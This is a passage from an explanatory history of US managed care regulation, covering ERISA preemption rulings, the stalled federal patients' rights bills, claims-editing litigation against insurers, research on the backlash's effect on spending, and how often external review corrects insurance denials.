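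That distinction was hard to apply. In one later case, an HMO had approved 24 hours in the hospital after a birth, and the baby died of an infection the day after going home. The parents blamed the HMO's discharge policy. The same appeals court treated this as a complaint about quality and sent the claims back to state court, although a lawyer could also have described the policy as a refusal to cover a second day. Judges elsewhere sometimes found that ERISA blocked claims against an HMO over its doctor's negligence, particularly when the doctor had failed to provide a treatment because the plan wouldn't pay for it.

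*Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) tested a different way of holding plans responsible. Cynthia Herdrich went to her HMO with abdominal pain, and six days later Dr. Lori Pegram found an inflamed mass. Pegram had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at an HMO-staffed facility more than 50 miles away instead of ordering one at the local hospital. Herdrich's appendix ruptured while she waited. She sued for malpractice and argued that the HMO had also violated ERISA by rewarding its doctors for limiting care. ERISA requires a fiduciary, someone entrusted with managing a plan, to act solely in the members' interest, and Herdrich said that a doctor with a bonus at stake could not do so.

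The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the ERISA claim. Pegram's choice combined a judgment about treatment with one about coverage, and the justices did not think Congress had meant to treat an HMO as a fiduciary when its own doctors made such mixed decisions. They reasoned that if any incentive to ration care breached fiduciary duty, lawsuits by patients could put every for-profit HMO out of business. They also thought that judging each decision on its medical merits would merely duplicate state malpractice law.

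Malpractice suits were still allowed, and Herdrich had already won $35,000 in one. But after the decision, patients could not use ERISA's duty of loyalty to challenge the incentive itself. A patient had to show that a particular doctor had given her bad care, even if the HMO rewarded all its doctors for doing less.

### Congress divides over the right to sue

Congress could have amended ERISA, and both chambers twice passed patient protection bills. In July 1999 the Senate approved a Republican bill by 53 votes to 47. Most of its protections covered only self-insured plans, on the theory that states could protect everyone else, and it did not let patients sue for damages. That October the House voted 275 to 151 for a much broader bill from Charlie Norwood, a Georgia Republican and former dentist, and John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat. The House bill covered nearly all private health plans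 and allowed injured patients to sue them under state law.

Negotiators could not reconcile the House and Senate bills. In August 2000, Gugliemo reported that they were still split along ideological lines, especially over HMO liability. The AMA backed the House version and threatened to make it an issue in that fall's elections.

Congress came closer to passing a bill in 2001. In June the Senate, newly under Democratic control, voted 59 to 36 for a bill from John McCain, Edward Kennedy and John Edwards. It let patients sue over medical decisions in state court, subject to whatever limits each state imposed. President George W. Bush threatened to veto it. Representative Charlie Norwood then agreed with Bush on a narrower right to sue, under federal rules and with damages for pain and suffering limited to $1.5 million. The House added those terms to its bill and passed it in August, 226 to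 203.

By then most members supported some right to sue, and the two bills overlapped on emergency care, access to specialists and external review. Members still disagreed over which law would govern the suits and how much a patient could win. Employers feared that they would be sued and that larger awards would raise premiums. Supporters of the Senate bill thought the House's terms would override state laws that already gave some patients stronger rights. The September 11 attacks in 2001 soon took up much of Congress's attention, and talks between the senators and the White House ended in summer 2002 without an agreement.

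Neither bill became law, so the provisions that both sides accepted failed along with the disputed one. In 2002, Mariner wrote in *Independent External Review of Health Maintenance Organizations' Medical-Necessity Decisions* that patients still had to look mainly to the states for protection. As a result, people in self-insured plans had no legal right to external review until after the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

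Jacobson finds it curious that such a broad backlash could not produce this law, and points to the AMA's declining power as one reason. That explanation is less convincing for 2001, when both chambers passed a bill. By then, the main obstacles were the president's veto threat and the disagreement over damages.

### The Labor Department acts by regulation

The Labor Department could change how plans handled claims without a new statute, because ERISA already required plans to give members a "full and fair review" of a denial and let the department define what that meant. In November 2000 the department replaced its old rules, which had given plans months to decide claims. After a postponement, the new rules took effect for health plans between July 2002 and January 2003.

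| Type of claim | Time to decide | Time to decide an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Other care that needs prior approval | 15 days | 30 days |
| Care already received | 30 days | 60 days |

Plans could sometimes take longer, mainly when they needed more information. For care that wasn't urgent, a plan with two levels of appeal had to complete both within the total time allowed. If a plan wanted to cut short a course of treatment it had already approved, it had to warn the patient early enough for her to appeal first.

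The rule also barred the person who had denied the claim, and that person's subordinates, from deciding the appeal. GAO had found that some review firms let reviewers hear appeals of their own denials. The new reviewer could not simply defer to the original decision, and if the dispute turned on medical judgment, the plan had to consult a health professional with suitable training who had not advised on the denial. Plans also had to give patients, free of charge, any internal guideline used in the denial. Many review firms had treated these guidelines as trade secrets.

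Unlike the state laws, the rule covered self-insured plans. But the plan or its contractor still decided the appeal, and a patient injured by a wrongful denial could recover no more than before. The department could improve the procedure under existing law, but only Congress could add a new remedy.

### Why external review survived and liability did not

States had meanwhile passed their own external review and liability laws, and health plans argued that ERISA preempted both. The Supreme Court upheld external review in 2002 but severely weakened the liability laws in 2004.

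The case about external review concerned Debra Moran, whose doctor recommended an unconventional shoulder operation by a surgeon outside her HMO, Rush Prudential. Rush refused and offered standard surgery by one of its own doctors instead. Moran asked for the independent review that Illinois law guaranteed, but Rush would not provide it. She had the operation anyway and sent Rush a bill for $94,841.27. A state judge then ordered the review. The independent surgeon found the operation medically necessary, although three doctors whom Rush consulted had found it unnecessary, and Rush still refused to pay.

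In *Rush Prudential HMO, Inc. v. Moran* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Moran, relying on ERISA's saving clause, which exempts state insurance laws from preemption. The majority considered an HMO an insurer because it takes a fixed fee and bears the risk that a member will need expensive care, so the Illinois law regulated insurance.

Rush replied that the law gave patients the kind of additional remedy *Pilot Life* had ruled out. The majority disagreed because a patient who won the review could get only the benefit the plan already owed. The law changed who decided whether care was necessary, and the majority saw this as more like getting a second opinion than going to court.

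That change could matter a great deal because Rush's contract gave it the "broadest possible discretion" to decide what was covered, and under an earlier Supreme Court decision judges may defer to a plan that has reserved such discretion. The independent doctor did not have to defer to Rush. The ruling also resolved uncertainty in Texas, where a federal appeals court had found that ERISA preempted the state's external review provisions. Consumer Reports' *CU Statement On U. S. Supreme Court Decision Relating To Independent Review* noted that about half of Texans with health insurance were in ERISA plans. The decision helped only those whose plans were insured.

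Two years later the Court considered Texas's liability law, which required health plans to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. Juan Davila's doctor had prescribed Vioxx for his arthritis, but Aetna refused to pay. He took another drug, Naprosyn, and said it caused a severe reaction that put him in the hospital. Ruby Calad had major surgery, and her doctor recommended a longer hospital stay than the one day a Cigna nurse approved. She went home, developed complications and had to return. Both sued under the Texas law. The Bush administration sided with the plans on preemption in a brief that the U.S. Department of Justice has published.

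In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the plans. Justice Clarence Thomas set out a two-part test. ERISA completely preempts a state claim if the patient could at some point have sued under ERISA for the benefit, and if the plan violated no legal duty independent of ERISA and the plan's terms. Davila's and Calad's claims met both conditions. Each complained only about a refusal of coverage. The Texas duty of care was not independent, because the statute did not make a plan liable for refusing treatment that its contract didn't cover, so a court would have to interpret the contract first.

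The saving clause could not rescue the law, even if the law counted as insurance regulation. A state could have someone outside the plan decide whether the plan owed a benefit, as Illinois had, but it could not let the patient collect damages beyond the benefit itself. Patients whose plan had refused coverage also could not rely on *Pegram*, which concerned a doctor who was treating the patient. Aetna and Cigna neither treated Davila and Calad nor employed their doctors.

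Thomas wrote that the two patients could have paid for the care themselves and sought reimbursement, or asked a judge for an emergency order. Davila might have been able to buy a supply of Vioxx. A patient in Calad's position would have had to pay for extra hospital days or find a lawyer while recovering from surgery. The Court did not decide whether either refusal was medically wrong. Vioxx's manufacturer withdrew it worldwide three months after the decision because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so it is hard to call Aetna's refusal to cover it a clear medical mistake.

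*Davila* still allowed some suits. ERISA does not cover plans for government or church employees, or insurance that people buy on their own, so those patients could still use state liability laws. Patients could also sue over poor treatment by a plan's own doctors. But a payer that only reviewed care for typical workers with private coverage was now safer from damages suits than an HMO whose doctors treated them.

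Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that precedent required the result but wrote separately to call ERISA's remedies unjust. She argued that the Court had left a "regulatory vacuum" by reading the law's preemption broadly and its remedies narrowly. She urged Congress or the Court to reconsider, and mentioned the government's suggestion that existing law might already allow some compensation from a plan's fiduciaries.

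### Doctors challenge automated claims editing

Doctors found a legal route that patients lacked. From 1999, physicians and state medical societies sued most of the largest managed care companies over how they paid claims, and federal judges combined the cases in Miami as *In re Managed Care Litigation*. The doctors alleged, among other things, that the companies' software systematically underpaid them.

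A doctor bills by listing a numerical code for each service, and the insurer's software checks the codes against rules called edits. Suppose a doctor sees a patient about high blood pressure and, at the same appointment, injects an arthritic knee. She bills $70 for the visit and $90 for the injection. An edit might deny payment for a visit billed on the same claim as an injection, because giving an injection includes a brief examination. The edit is reasonable if the patient came only for the injection. But this patient also needed a separate consultation, so the doctor adds a two-digit modifier to the visit code to show that. If the software ignores the modifier, the insurer pays $90 instead of $160.

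Combining two services into one payment in this way is called bundling. The doctors also complained of downcoding, in which the software replaces the code for a complex visit with a lower-paying code without anyone reading the medical record. Some bundling is legitimate, since a surgeon should not charge separately for closing an incision. But doctors often could not find out which edits an insurer used, so they could not easily tell sound edits from bad ones.

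In the invented example, an insurer that applied the faulty edit to 100,000 claims a year would keep $7 million, while each doctor would have to decide whether $70 was worth disputing. A nurse could make an exception to a rule, but an edit applies it to every claim, so a small error, or a deliberate choice to underpay, can add up to a large sum without anyone deciding individual claims. The patient has usually already had the care, so the doctor bears most of the immediate loss.

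The doctors relied mainly on RICO, a federal law against racketeering, and alleged that the companies had conspired to defraud them. ERISA displaces state laws but leaves other federal laws in place, so it did not block these claims. In 2002 Judge Federico Moreno let the doctors proceed as a national class but refused to let patients do the same in their parallel case. A federal appeals court upheld the doctors' class for the racketeering claims in 2004.

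Aetna had already settled in May 2003, agreeing to pay $100 million to doctors, $20 million to set up a foundation and up to $50 million in legal fees. Its promised changes to business practices were probably worth more to doctors than the cash. Aetna agreed to disclose its edits, follow many of the standard coding rules, stop automatically downcoding office visits and let doctors take billing disputes to an outside reviewer. It also accepted a definition of medical necessity based on what a physician "exercising prudent clinical judgment" would provide, though the definition still allowed it to prefer a cheaper treatment likely to work as well.

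Cigna agreed to similar terms that September, and Health Net, Prudential, WellPoint and Humana settled in 2005. The companies that settled did not admit wrongdoing. UnitedHealth and Coventry kept fighting, and in 2006 Moreno ruled for them because the doctors had not produced enough evidence of a conspiracy, so no jury ever decided whether the insurers had used the software to cheat doctors.

Aetna's and Cigna's promises ran until 2007, and most of the others expired around the end of the decade. Both Aetna and Cigna kept using the definition of medical necessity in their coverage policies after their promises expired. The limits on downcoding were less durable. In 2025 Cigna announced that it would pay for some complex office visits at one level lower when the information on the claim did not seem to support the code, unless the doctor sent records to justify it.

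## Insurers retreat from review, and costs rise, 1999 to 2005

On November 8, 1999, a month after the House voted to let patients sue their health plans under state law, UnitedHealth said it would stop requiring doctors to get its approval for most care. It was the country's second-largest health insurer and covered 14.5 million people. By the company's account, review cost more than it saved. Its chief medical officer, Archelle Georgiou, said the company spent $100 million a year on review and approved 99 percent of requests, according to California Healthline's *UNITEDHEALTH*.

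### What UnitedHealth gave up and what it kept

Doctors still had to notify UnitedHealth when they admitted a patient or ordered home care or expensive equipment. Its staff could suggest a cheaper treatment, but the doctor now made the final decision about what was necessary. The company still refused to pay for anything the contract excluded. According to the Washington Post's *HMO to Leave Care Decisions Up to Doctors*, it also kept prior authorization for several procedures that are often cosmetic, such as removing unsightly veins.

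UnitedHealth planned to replace case-by-case approval with report cards on doctors. It already used computers to track doctors' costs and their patients' results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Health Plan Halts Reviews of Doctor Decisions*. The company would urge doctors with unusually high costs to change their habits and could drop those who didn't from its network, though it told the New York Times in *Big H.M.O. to Give Decisions on Care Back to Doctors* that it rarely did so.

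Under this system, no patient waited for an answer or received a denial letter. But a patient whose doctor had become wary of ordering scans had no denial to appeal. The internists' professional college also worried that doctors with sicker patients would look expensive and lose their contracts, according to ACP-ASIM Observer's *College applauds UnitedHealthcare but worries about other cost controls* (1999).

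Ten months later, Terry reported in the magazine Medical Economics (*What's in the box?*) that UnitedHealth had kept other controls too. It still had a list of preferred drugs and restricted HMO patients to its own specialists. Eye doctors and psychiatrists complained that the separate companies managing their services for UnitedHealth still reviewed their decisions strictly.

UnitedHealth was also cutting what it paid doctors. Lee Newcomer, a senior executive, answered "Good contracts" when asked how the company would control costs without review. A Rhode Island gastroenterologist told Terry that UnitedHealth paid $274 to $294 for a simple colonoscopy, while the local Blue Cross plan paid $438 to $490.

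### Whether review really cost more than it saved

John Stone, an aide to Representative Charlie Norwood, said UnitedHealth had found it was spending $100 million a year to deny $20 million in coverage. The Princeton economist Uwe Reinhardt told Salon (*Letting docs decide*, 1999) that an insurer that supervised every decision and refused only 1 percent of them was "obviously" losing money.

That reasoning leaves out the sentinel effect. On Stone's figures, review would still have paid for itself if it had deterred doctors from making $80 million worth of requests.

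UnitedHealth's own trials are better evidence than its denial rate because the doctors knew they no longer needed approval, unlike the doctors in the earlier New York trial. The company said that medical costs fell 8 percent in Tennessee after it dropped prior authorization there in 1998, and that hospital days fell 9 percent in other trials.

These results suggest that deterrence was not saving much, but they have two weaknesses. When UnitedHealth ended review, it also introduced "care coordination", with staff who scheduled hospital tests promptly, arranged equipment at home and followed up with patients after discharge. That work could have hidden a resulting rise in spending. Doctors may also have kept their habits from review. The company's chairman, William McGuire, said most doctors had by then absorbed the cost control that managed care once imposed on them. If he was right, a trial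 lasting a year or so could easily be too short to show a slow return to older habits.

The financial gain from ending review was also smaller than the headlines implied. The Los Angeles Times' *Fresh Take by an HMO* put UnitedHealth's spending on review the previous year at $128 million. Heimoff (1999), in *What if They Threw a Revolution And No Health Plans Showed Up?*, describes that sum as the salaries of reviewers whom the company was moving into care coordination. UnitedHealth cut its monitoring staff by only 20 percent and expected the layoffs to save $25 million a year, so most of the money went on paying much the same people to do different work. The gain also depended on what it cost to have people read each request, which automation would later reduce.

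### How far other plans followed

Rival insurers publicly dismissed the announcement. PacifiCare's medical director said it was "nothing new." Health Net's medical director called it "a great marketing strategy" and regretted that her company hadn't thought of it first. Humana expected to keep reviewing doctors' decisions. But within two weeks, Aetna's chairman said he wanted to move in the same direction.

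By the following summer, only HealthPartners, a Minneapolis plan, had gone as far as UnitedHealth. It required approval for just 50 of 9,500 procedures and relied on guidelines written by a separate medical institute. Terry found that others loosened review more cautiously. Aetna required prior authorization for fewer than 10 percent of tests and procedures and had dropped it for CT and MRI scans. Cigna had cut its list of procedures needing approval by 44 percent but still reviewed hospital admissions, and its chief medical officer predicted that care would worsen and costs would rise if it stopped.

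Many doctors noticed little difference, partly because insurers had rarely overruled them and partly because the phone calls continued. The average HMO approved 97 percent of requests, according to the industry's trade association. Aetna told doctors to call about certain procedures whether it required approval or only notification, so an office could not tell which kind of call it was making until the medical director started asking questions. But a Michigan family doctor with many UnitedHealth patients said her staff now spent much less time on the phone.

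The Center for Studying Health System Change, a research group, documented the wider retreat in interviews it conducted in 12 communities every two years. Insurance Journal's *Health Plans Facing Managed Care Backlash* (2004) reports that many plans had expanded their networks, stopped requiring referrals from a primary care doctor and dropped prior approval for many tests and procedures. In 2000 and 2001, the plans told interviewers that use of care had not changed much as a result.

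### Why insurers retreated

The new state laws cannot fully explain insurers' retreat from review. The common ones restricted review of particular services, such as maternity stays and emergency care, but did not ban prior authorization in general. UnitedHealth dropped prior authorization for most care across the country, including in states with few protections.

Fear of future laws and lawsuits probably had more influence. UnitedHealth said it was "no secret" that lawmakers wanted to end much of this practice. Stone pointed out that under the House bill, a plan that left medical decisions to doctors would be safe from malpractice suits. Class actions against several insurers had also begun that fall. Newcomer denied that any of this was the motive, saying the company had started planning the change three years earlier, before patients' rights and liability became issues. But state legislatures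 were already busy with managed care bills by then, in 1996.

Insurers also had commercial reasons, since employers competing for workers were moving away from restrictive plans. UnitedHealth made its announcement as the annual enrollment season opened for federal employees, when 8 million people could switch plans, and said it hoped to attract members. By January 2000 its enrollment from employers and individuals had grown by 6 percent in a year, a solid gain but too small to worry competitors much.

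Gregg Bloche of Georgetown University and David Studdert of Harvard argued in 2004 that insurers retreated from review mainly because of pressure from angry and anxious customers, along with investors' fears and the renewed bargaining power of hospitals and doctors. They thought law mattered mostly because insurers that expected to lose in court or in the legislature changed their business before they had to. Their argument is persuasive, but the separate causes are hard to measure because the same public anger drove customers, legislators and juries.

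Later events suggest that insurers responded more to expectations than to the laws themselves. Plans began restoring some review in 2002 and 2003, when the state laws were still in force but employers wanted relief from rising premiums. The federal bill had also stalled by then, so the timing cannot show whether the weaker economy or the weaker threat from Congress mattered more. Stone had warned in 1999 that UnitedHealth could reverse its policy as soon as the bill was dead.

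In *UNITED HEALTHCARE*, a statement in the Congressional Record, Senator Grams, an opponent of regulation, instead called the decision proof that the market could handle patients' rights better than Congress. He still supported the Senate's narrower bill.

### Did the backlash raise spending?

Health spending stayed at about 13.3 percent of the American economy from 1993 to 2000, then rose to 15.9 percent by 2007. The timing suggests that managed care had been holding costs down and that costs rose when the backlash weakened it. Maxim Pinkovskiy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested this by comparing places where managed care had been strong with places where it had been weak. If managed care had been saving money, restricting it should have raised spending most where it was strongest.

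Pinkovskiy (2014), in *The Impact of the Political Response to the Managed Care Backlash*, used data on all 50 states from 1994 to 2005 and about 750 state regulations. The measure of managed care's strength was the share of each state's population in HMOs in 1995. In simplified form, the model is

*P*<sub>now</sub> = *δP*<sub>last year</sub> + *βR* + *γRH* + state and year effects

where *P* is health spending as a percentage of the state's economy, *R* is the number of regulations in force the year before, and *H* is the HMO share. The coefficient *γ* shows how much more a regulation raised spending where HMOs were common. The estimates were −0.007 for *β* and 0.119 for *γ*. For a state with the average 15.22 regulations and an HMO share of 0.145, the yearly effect is

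15.22 × (−0.007 + 0.119 × 0.145) ≈ 0.16 percentage points

The estimate of *δ* was almost exactly 1, so each year's increase carried over into the next. By 2005, according to the model, patient care took up 13.48 percent of the economy instead of the 11.52 percent it would have taken without the backlash, a difference of about $235 billion a year.

That figure is very uncertain, and its size depends heavily on the choice of method. The 90 percent confidence interval for the 2005 estimate barely excluded zero. In a simpler model that left out the previous year's spending, regulation appeared to have lowered costs, and two standard methods that included it produced smaller, statistically insignificant estimates. Pinkovskiy had good reasons for preferring the main model, since health spending changes slowly and the standard methods perform badly on slow-changing data.

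A later version, *The impact of the managed care backlash on health care spending* (Pinkovskiy 2020), used county data on hospital spending as a share of personal income. Pinkovskiy found that each regulation raised the growth rate of that share by 1.4 percentage points more in a county with the most intensive managed care possible than in one with the least. That effect could account for over 90 percent of the national acceleration between 1995–2000 and 2001–2005. In counties with many HMO members, the hospital share had been shrinking before the year their state passed the most regulations. Two years afterward, it was growing by nearly 5 percent a year.

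The county study also allowed for spending trends that varied with the strength of managed care for reasons unrelated to the laws. Insurers were loosening review nationally, which could have raised spending most in HMO-heavy counties even without new laws. Hospital mergers could also have raised spending. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes* describes how hospital chains built local systems large enough to demand higher prices from insurers. Pinkovskiy found that changes in hospital concentration did not explain the result.

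Much of the extra money seems to have gone to people who provide care. In the 2014 estimates, the backlash raised average pay in health care by about 14 percent relative to income per person, and employment in the sector rose by about 4 percent. Hospital stays and days in the hospital rose by 6 to 8 percent. The backlash did not reduce deaths among people under 65, but about 8 percent fewer people quit their jobs for health reasons, so some chronically ill people may have benefited. The 2020 study also found no effect on deaths, though it could not rule out a reduction large enough to justify the cost.

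Pinkovskiy attributed the 2014 estimate to more than the laws themselves. A state that passed many regulations probably also enforced them more strictly and seemed more likely to pass tougher ones, and both could have changed insurers' behavior in ways the laws did not require.

### Why patients reported little change

*Impacts of managed care patient protection laws on health services utilization* found almost none of the effects that supporters of the new laws had hoped for. The study used interviews with 149,688 adults in 48 states and the District of Columbia, conducted in three waves between 1996 and 2001. Hall, one of its authors, compiled the laws from legal sources and asked three to five regulators in each state to check the compilation. The researchers used a fixed-effects analysis, which removes lasting differences between the units it compares, to see whether people's answers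 changed after a law passed.

The laws had little or no effect on trust, satisfaction or the use of care. The researchers found broadly the same when they looked separately at people in poor health, people with low incomes and HMO members. The exceptions were significant effects on emergency room visits in the full sample and on trust in doctors among people with low incomes. The researchers tested so many possible effects that these two could have arisen by chance.

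People had complained mostly about their plans, and trust in doctors had little room to rise. In the same series of surveys, the share of privately insured people who trusted their doctor to put their medical needs first was 91.6 percent in 1997 and 92.9 percent in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Consumer Confidence in U.S. Health System Slightly Increased Between 1997 and 2002*.

The finding that use of care did not change seems harder to reconcile with a large rise in spending. The survey researchers also compared people before and after the laws passed, so they should have picked up the effects of political pressure even if the laws had no effect of their own and only marked the places where that pressure was strong.

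Timing is a better explanation, because the interviews ended in 2001, while Pinkovskiy found the sharpest rise in hospital spending two years after a state's main burst of legislation. Health plans described the same delay. They saw little change in the use of care in 2000 and 2001, but many had changed their minds by 2002 and 2003, after looser review had become common. Doctors may have needed time to resume requests they had stopped making under review.

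Prices probably explain some of the difference too. A survey of visits and hospital stays cannot detect a plan paying more for each one, and the 2014 estimates point mainly to higher pay. The 2020 study instead suggests that hospital admissions rose, but the survey would also have missed that increase if most of it came after 2001. So both findings can be right. By 2001 the laws had done little that patients noticed, and the broader retreat from managed care raised spending in the years that followed.

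### Review returns, and patients pay more

As employers faced double-digit premium increases, plans in six of the 12 communities brought back prior authorization for selected services in 2002 and 2003. Glen Mays of the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and two colleagues documented the change in *Health Affairs*, according to the university's announcement, *Driven By Rising Costs, Managed Care Plans Dust Off Practices* (2004). PLANSPONSOR's *Health Plans Implement Cost Containment Strategies* gives the researchers' counts for 56 plans.

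| Type of review | Plans using it more | Plans using it less |
|---|---|---|
| Review after treatment, and profiling of doctors | 15 | 2 |
| Concurrent review | 7 | 2 |
| Review of prescription drugs | 7 | 0 |
| Review of outpatient procedures | 5 | 0 |
| Review of specialist referrals | 4 | 1 |

Most plans concentrated their new approval requirements on expensive services that they thought doctors overused, such as scans, outpatient surgery and physical therapy. They showed little interest in returning to approval for everything, and many of the new requirements were less strict than those they had dropped. But some plans extended concurrent review from HMOs to PPOs, which members had often chosen for their looser controls.

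Plans also made patients pay more of the cost. Thirty-five of the 56 raised copayments (fixed fees for each service) and deductibles (the amounts patients pay before coverage begins). Five replaced copayments with coinsurance, a percentage of the bill. Insurers were also promoting plans that combined higher cost sharing with a health spending account, but few people had enrolled.

Higher cost sharing can discourage care even when no reviewer denies it. Suppose a woman with a persistent headache must pay the first $1,000 of her medical bills each year, and her doctor suggests an $800 scan. Her plan has approved the scan, but she may decide to wait. She knows less than a reviewer would about whether she needs it, and if she is short of money, she may skip it even if she needs it. The insurer saves nothing on the scan, since she would have paid for it, but it avoids paying for any treatment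 the scan would have led to.

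## Which remedies lasted, and how much external review corrects, 1999 to 2026

Most of the protections that states passed in the 1990s outlasted insurers' retreat from their own reviews and are still in force. Congress has since written several of them into federal law, which also protects people in self-insured plans. The main exception is the right to sue a health plan for the harm a denial causes. External review now extends to nearly all private coverage, but patients use it so rarely that it corrects only a tiny share of denials.

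### The 1990s remedies in 2026

The last two columns of this table are rough judgments.

| Remedy | Status in 2026 | Protects people in self-insured plans? | Cost to insurers | Easy to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer licensing and standards | In force in the states; federal claims rules overlap with them | Only through the federal rules | Low | Mostly |
| Minimum maternity stays | In force as federal law | Yes | Low | Yes |
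| Gag-clause bans | In force in the states and in Medicare and Medicaid plans | Partly, where an insurer's doctors also serve the plan | Very low | Yes |
| Emergency care | Absorbed into federal law in 2010, expanded in 2022 | Yes | Moderate | Partly |
| Any-willing-provider rules | In force in many states | Mostly not | High | Yes |
| Right to sue for damages | Blocked by ERISA for most employer coverage since 2004 | No | Potentially high | No |
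| External review | Absorbed into federal law in 2010; little used | Yes | Low at current use | Yes |

States are still adding rules for reviewers. In California's workers' compensation system, which pays to treat workplace injuries, review programs have needed accreditation since 2018. More oversight rules took effect in April 2026, according to CWCI's *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes* (2026).

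Gag-clause bans remain mostly state law. Fuchs notes that a federal ban nearly passed in 1996. In 1997, Congress passed a narrower one that covered Medicare and Medicaid plans.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 applied the prudent layperson rule for emergencies to employer plans and insurers nationwide, and barred them from requiring prior authorization for emergency care. InsuranceNewsNet's *T.D. 9744* reprints the final rules on these protections. The No Surprises Act, in effect since 2022, limits what patients owe when an out-of-network doctor or hospital treats them in an emergency.

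Rules may have been more likely to survive if they were cheap for insurers, easy to verify and safe from ERISA, but they evidently didn't have to be cheap or simple. Minimum maternity stays had all three advantages. Any-willing-provider rules, however, weakened insurers' bargaining power, and HMOs fought Kentucky's version to the U.S. Supreme Court, which unanimously upheld it in 2003 as insurance regulation. Emergency coverage isn't especially cheap either, and people can argue about what a prudent layperson would have thought.

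ERISA explains which remedies lasted better than cost does. For most patients, it blocked only one of the seven remedies, the right to sue, which is also the one they lack today. This explanation is partly circular, though, because Congress can protect any rule from ERISA by passing it as federal law. The Affordable Care Act enacted versions of the protections that both sides had accepted in 2001 and left ERISA's limits on damages in place. Cost probably mattered at that stage, since employers had objected to damages far more than to an outside opinion on a single treatment. Because only one of the seven remedies clearly failed, the record can't fully separate the effect of cost from that of legal vulnerability.

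### How external review reached self-insured plans

After *Moran*, states could guarantee external review only to people in insured plans. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required self-insured plans to provide it too, but exempted any plan that already existed when the act became law and did not change too much afterward. In July 2010, the three federal departments that share authority over private coverage issued *Interim Final Rules for Group Health Plans and Health Insurance Issuers* (2010) in the Federal Register.

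States could keep their own external review systems if they met 16 minimum protections based on a model law from the state insurance regulators' association. States with similar systems that fell short had until 2018 to meet them. According to *Affordable Care Act*, from the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), 45 states and the District of Columbia now have a compliant process. Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Texas and Wisconsin do not, although Texas was a pioneer of external review in 1997.

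Insurers in those five states can use a process run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or contract with accredited private reviewers. Self-insured employer plans generally hire private reviewers too. Reviewers hired this way are less independent than those in Vermont's 1990s system, where the state held the contract, because they may want the plan's business again. Federal rules are meant to limit this problem by requiring random assignment and barring conflicts of interest.

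A legal right to review also depends on having a reviewer available. As of July 1, 2026, the HHS process was unavailable. It reopened about a month later, and August 3 was its first full business day, according to a CMS notice (2026). People whose filing deadline fell during the closure could get an extension to October 2, as the federal insurance website explains in *External review*. The extension preserved their right to file, but anyone waiting for treatment still faced the delay.

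### One case from denial to binding decision

Suppose a woman's doctor asks her health plan to approve back surgery that isn't urgent. According to CMS's *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2025), the plan has 15 days to answer the request and 30 to decide an appeal, the same deadlines the Labor Department set in 2000. If the plan decides the surgery isn't medically necessary, it must give its reasons, describe the standard it applied and explain how to appeal.

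She then has 180 days to appeal to the plan, usually in writing, and can send records and respond to the plan's evidence. An individual policy can have only one level of internal appeal, but a group plan can have two.

If the plan still refuses, she can ask for external review. Under the minimum standards for state systems, she has at least four months to do so. The case goes, at random or by rotation, to an accredited review organization with no ties to her, her doctor or the insurer. She has five business days to send more information, which the reviewers must consider and forward to the plan. The plan pays for the review. Some states may charge her a filing fee of up to $25, but they must refund it if she wins.

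The reviewers have up to 45 days, and their decision binds both her and the plan. The three decision periods add up to 90 days, not counting the time she and her doctor need to prepare each appeal. In an urgent case, each decision must come within 72 hours, and she can start the internal appeal and the external review at the same time. She can also skip the internal appeal if the plan seriously violates the rules for handling it.

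External review would not help her if the plan had refused because her contract excludes back surgery, since the federal process does not cover purely contractual disputes. It covers disputes that involve medical judgment, along with retroactive cancellations of coverage and disputes under the No Surprises Act.

Two recent cases show how much money can be at stake in an external review. The California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates most health plans in the state, describes one in its *2024 Annual Report*. A boy it calls Liam spent two days in the hospital with a swollen mass on his neck. His plan called the stay unnecessary, leaving his parents with a bill of more than $16,000, until an independent reviewer found that he had needed it. *This Little-Known Appeal Could Force Your Insurer to Pay for Lifesaving Care* (Eldeib, 2025) describes how Teressa Sutton-Schulman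 requested an external appeal after her husband's treatment had cost the couple more than $70,000. The outside reviewer, Dr. Neal Goldenberg, helped overturn the denial.

Both patients had already received the care, so review spared them the bill. A family that could neither pay nor get treatment on credit would have needed the decision much sooner.

Regulators sometimes have to enforce even binding review decisions. After losing a review, California plans have five working days to pay for past care or authorize future care. In 2024 the state's Department of Managed Health Care fined Anthem Blue Cross $690,000 for paying late.

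### How many denials appeals correct

The share of denials that appeals correct is

share corrected = share appealed × overturn rate

If patients appeal 10 percent of denials and win 80 percent of those appeals, the process corrects 8 percent of all denials. The people who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be lower than 80 percent.

If every appeal was decided correctly, the 8 percent of denials overturned on appeal were wrong and the 2 percent upheld were right. Patients didn't appeal the other 90 percent, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent. A more accurate estimate requires examining a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed.

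KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) provide figures for the same calculation. The figures for the marketplace, where people buy individual coverage under the Affordable Care Act, cover in-network claims in the states that use HealthCare.gov.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Corrected | Possible wrongful share |
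|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 8–98% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 9.3–97.8% |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 1.8–95.4% |
| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 0.1–99.8% |

All the real figures are for appeals to the insurer or Medicare, before any external review. Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly reversed roughly 380,000 refusals. KFF points out that some original requests may have lacked documents the plan needed. A plan that approves a request once the documents arrive may have been right to refuse it earlier. So even the lower end of the range could overstate how often reviewers misjudged the information they had.

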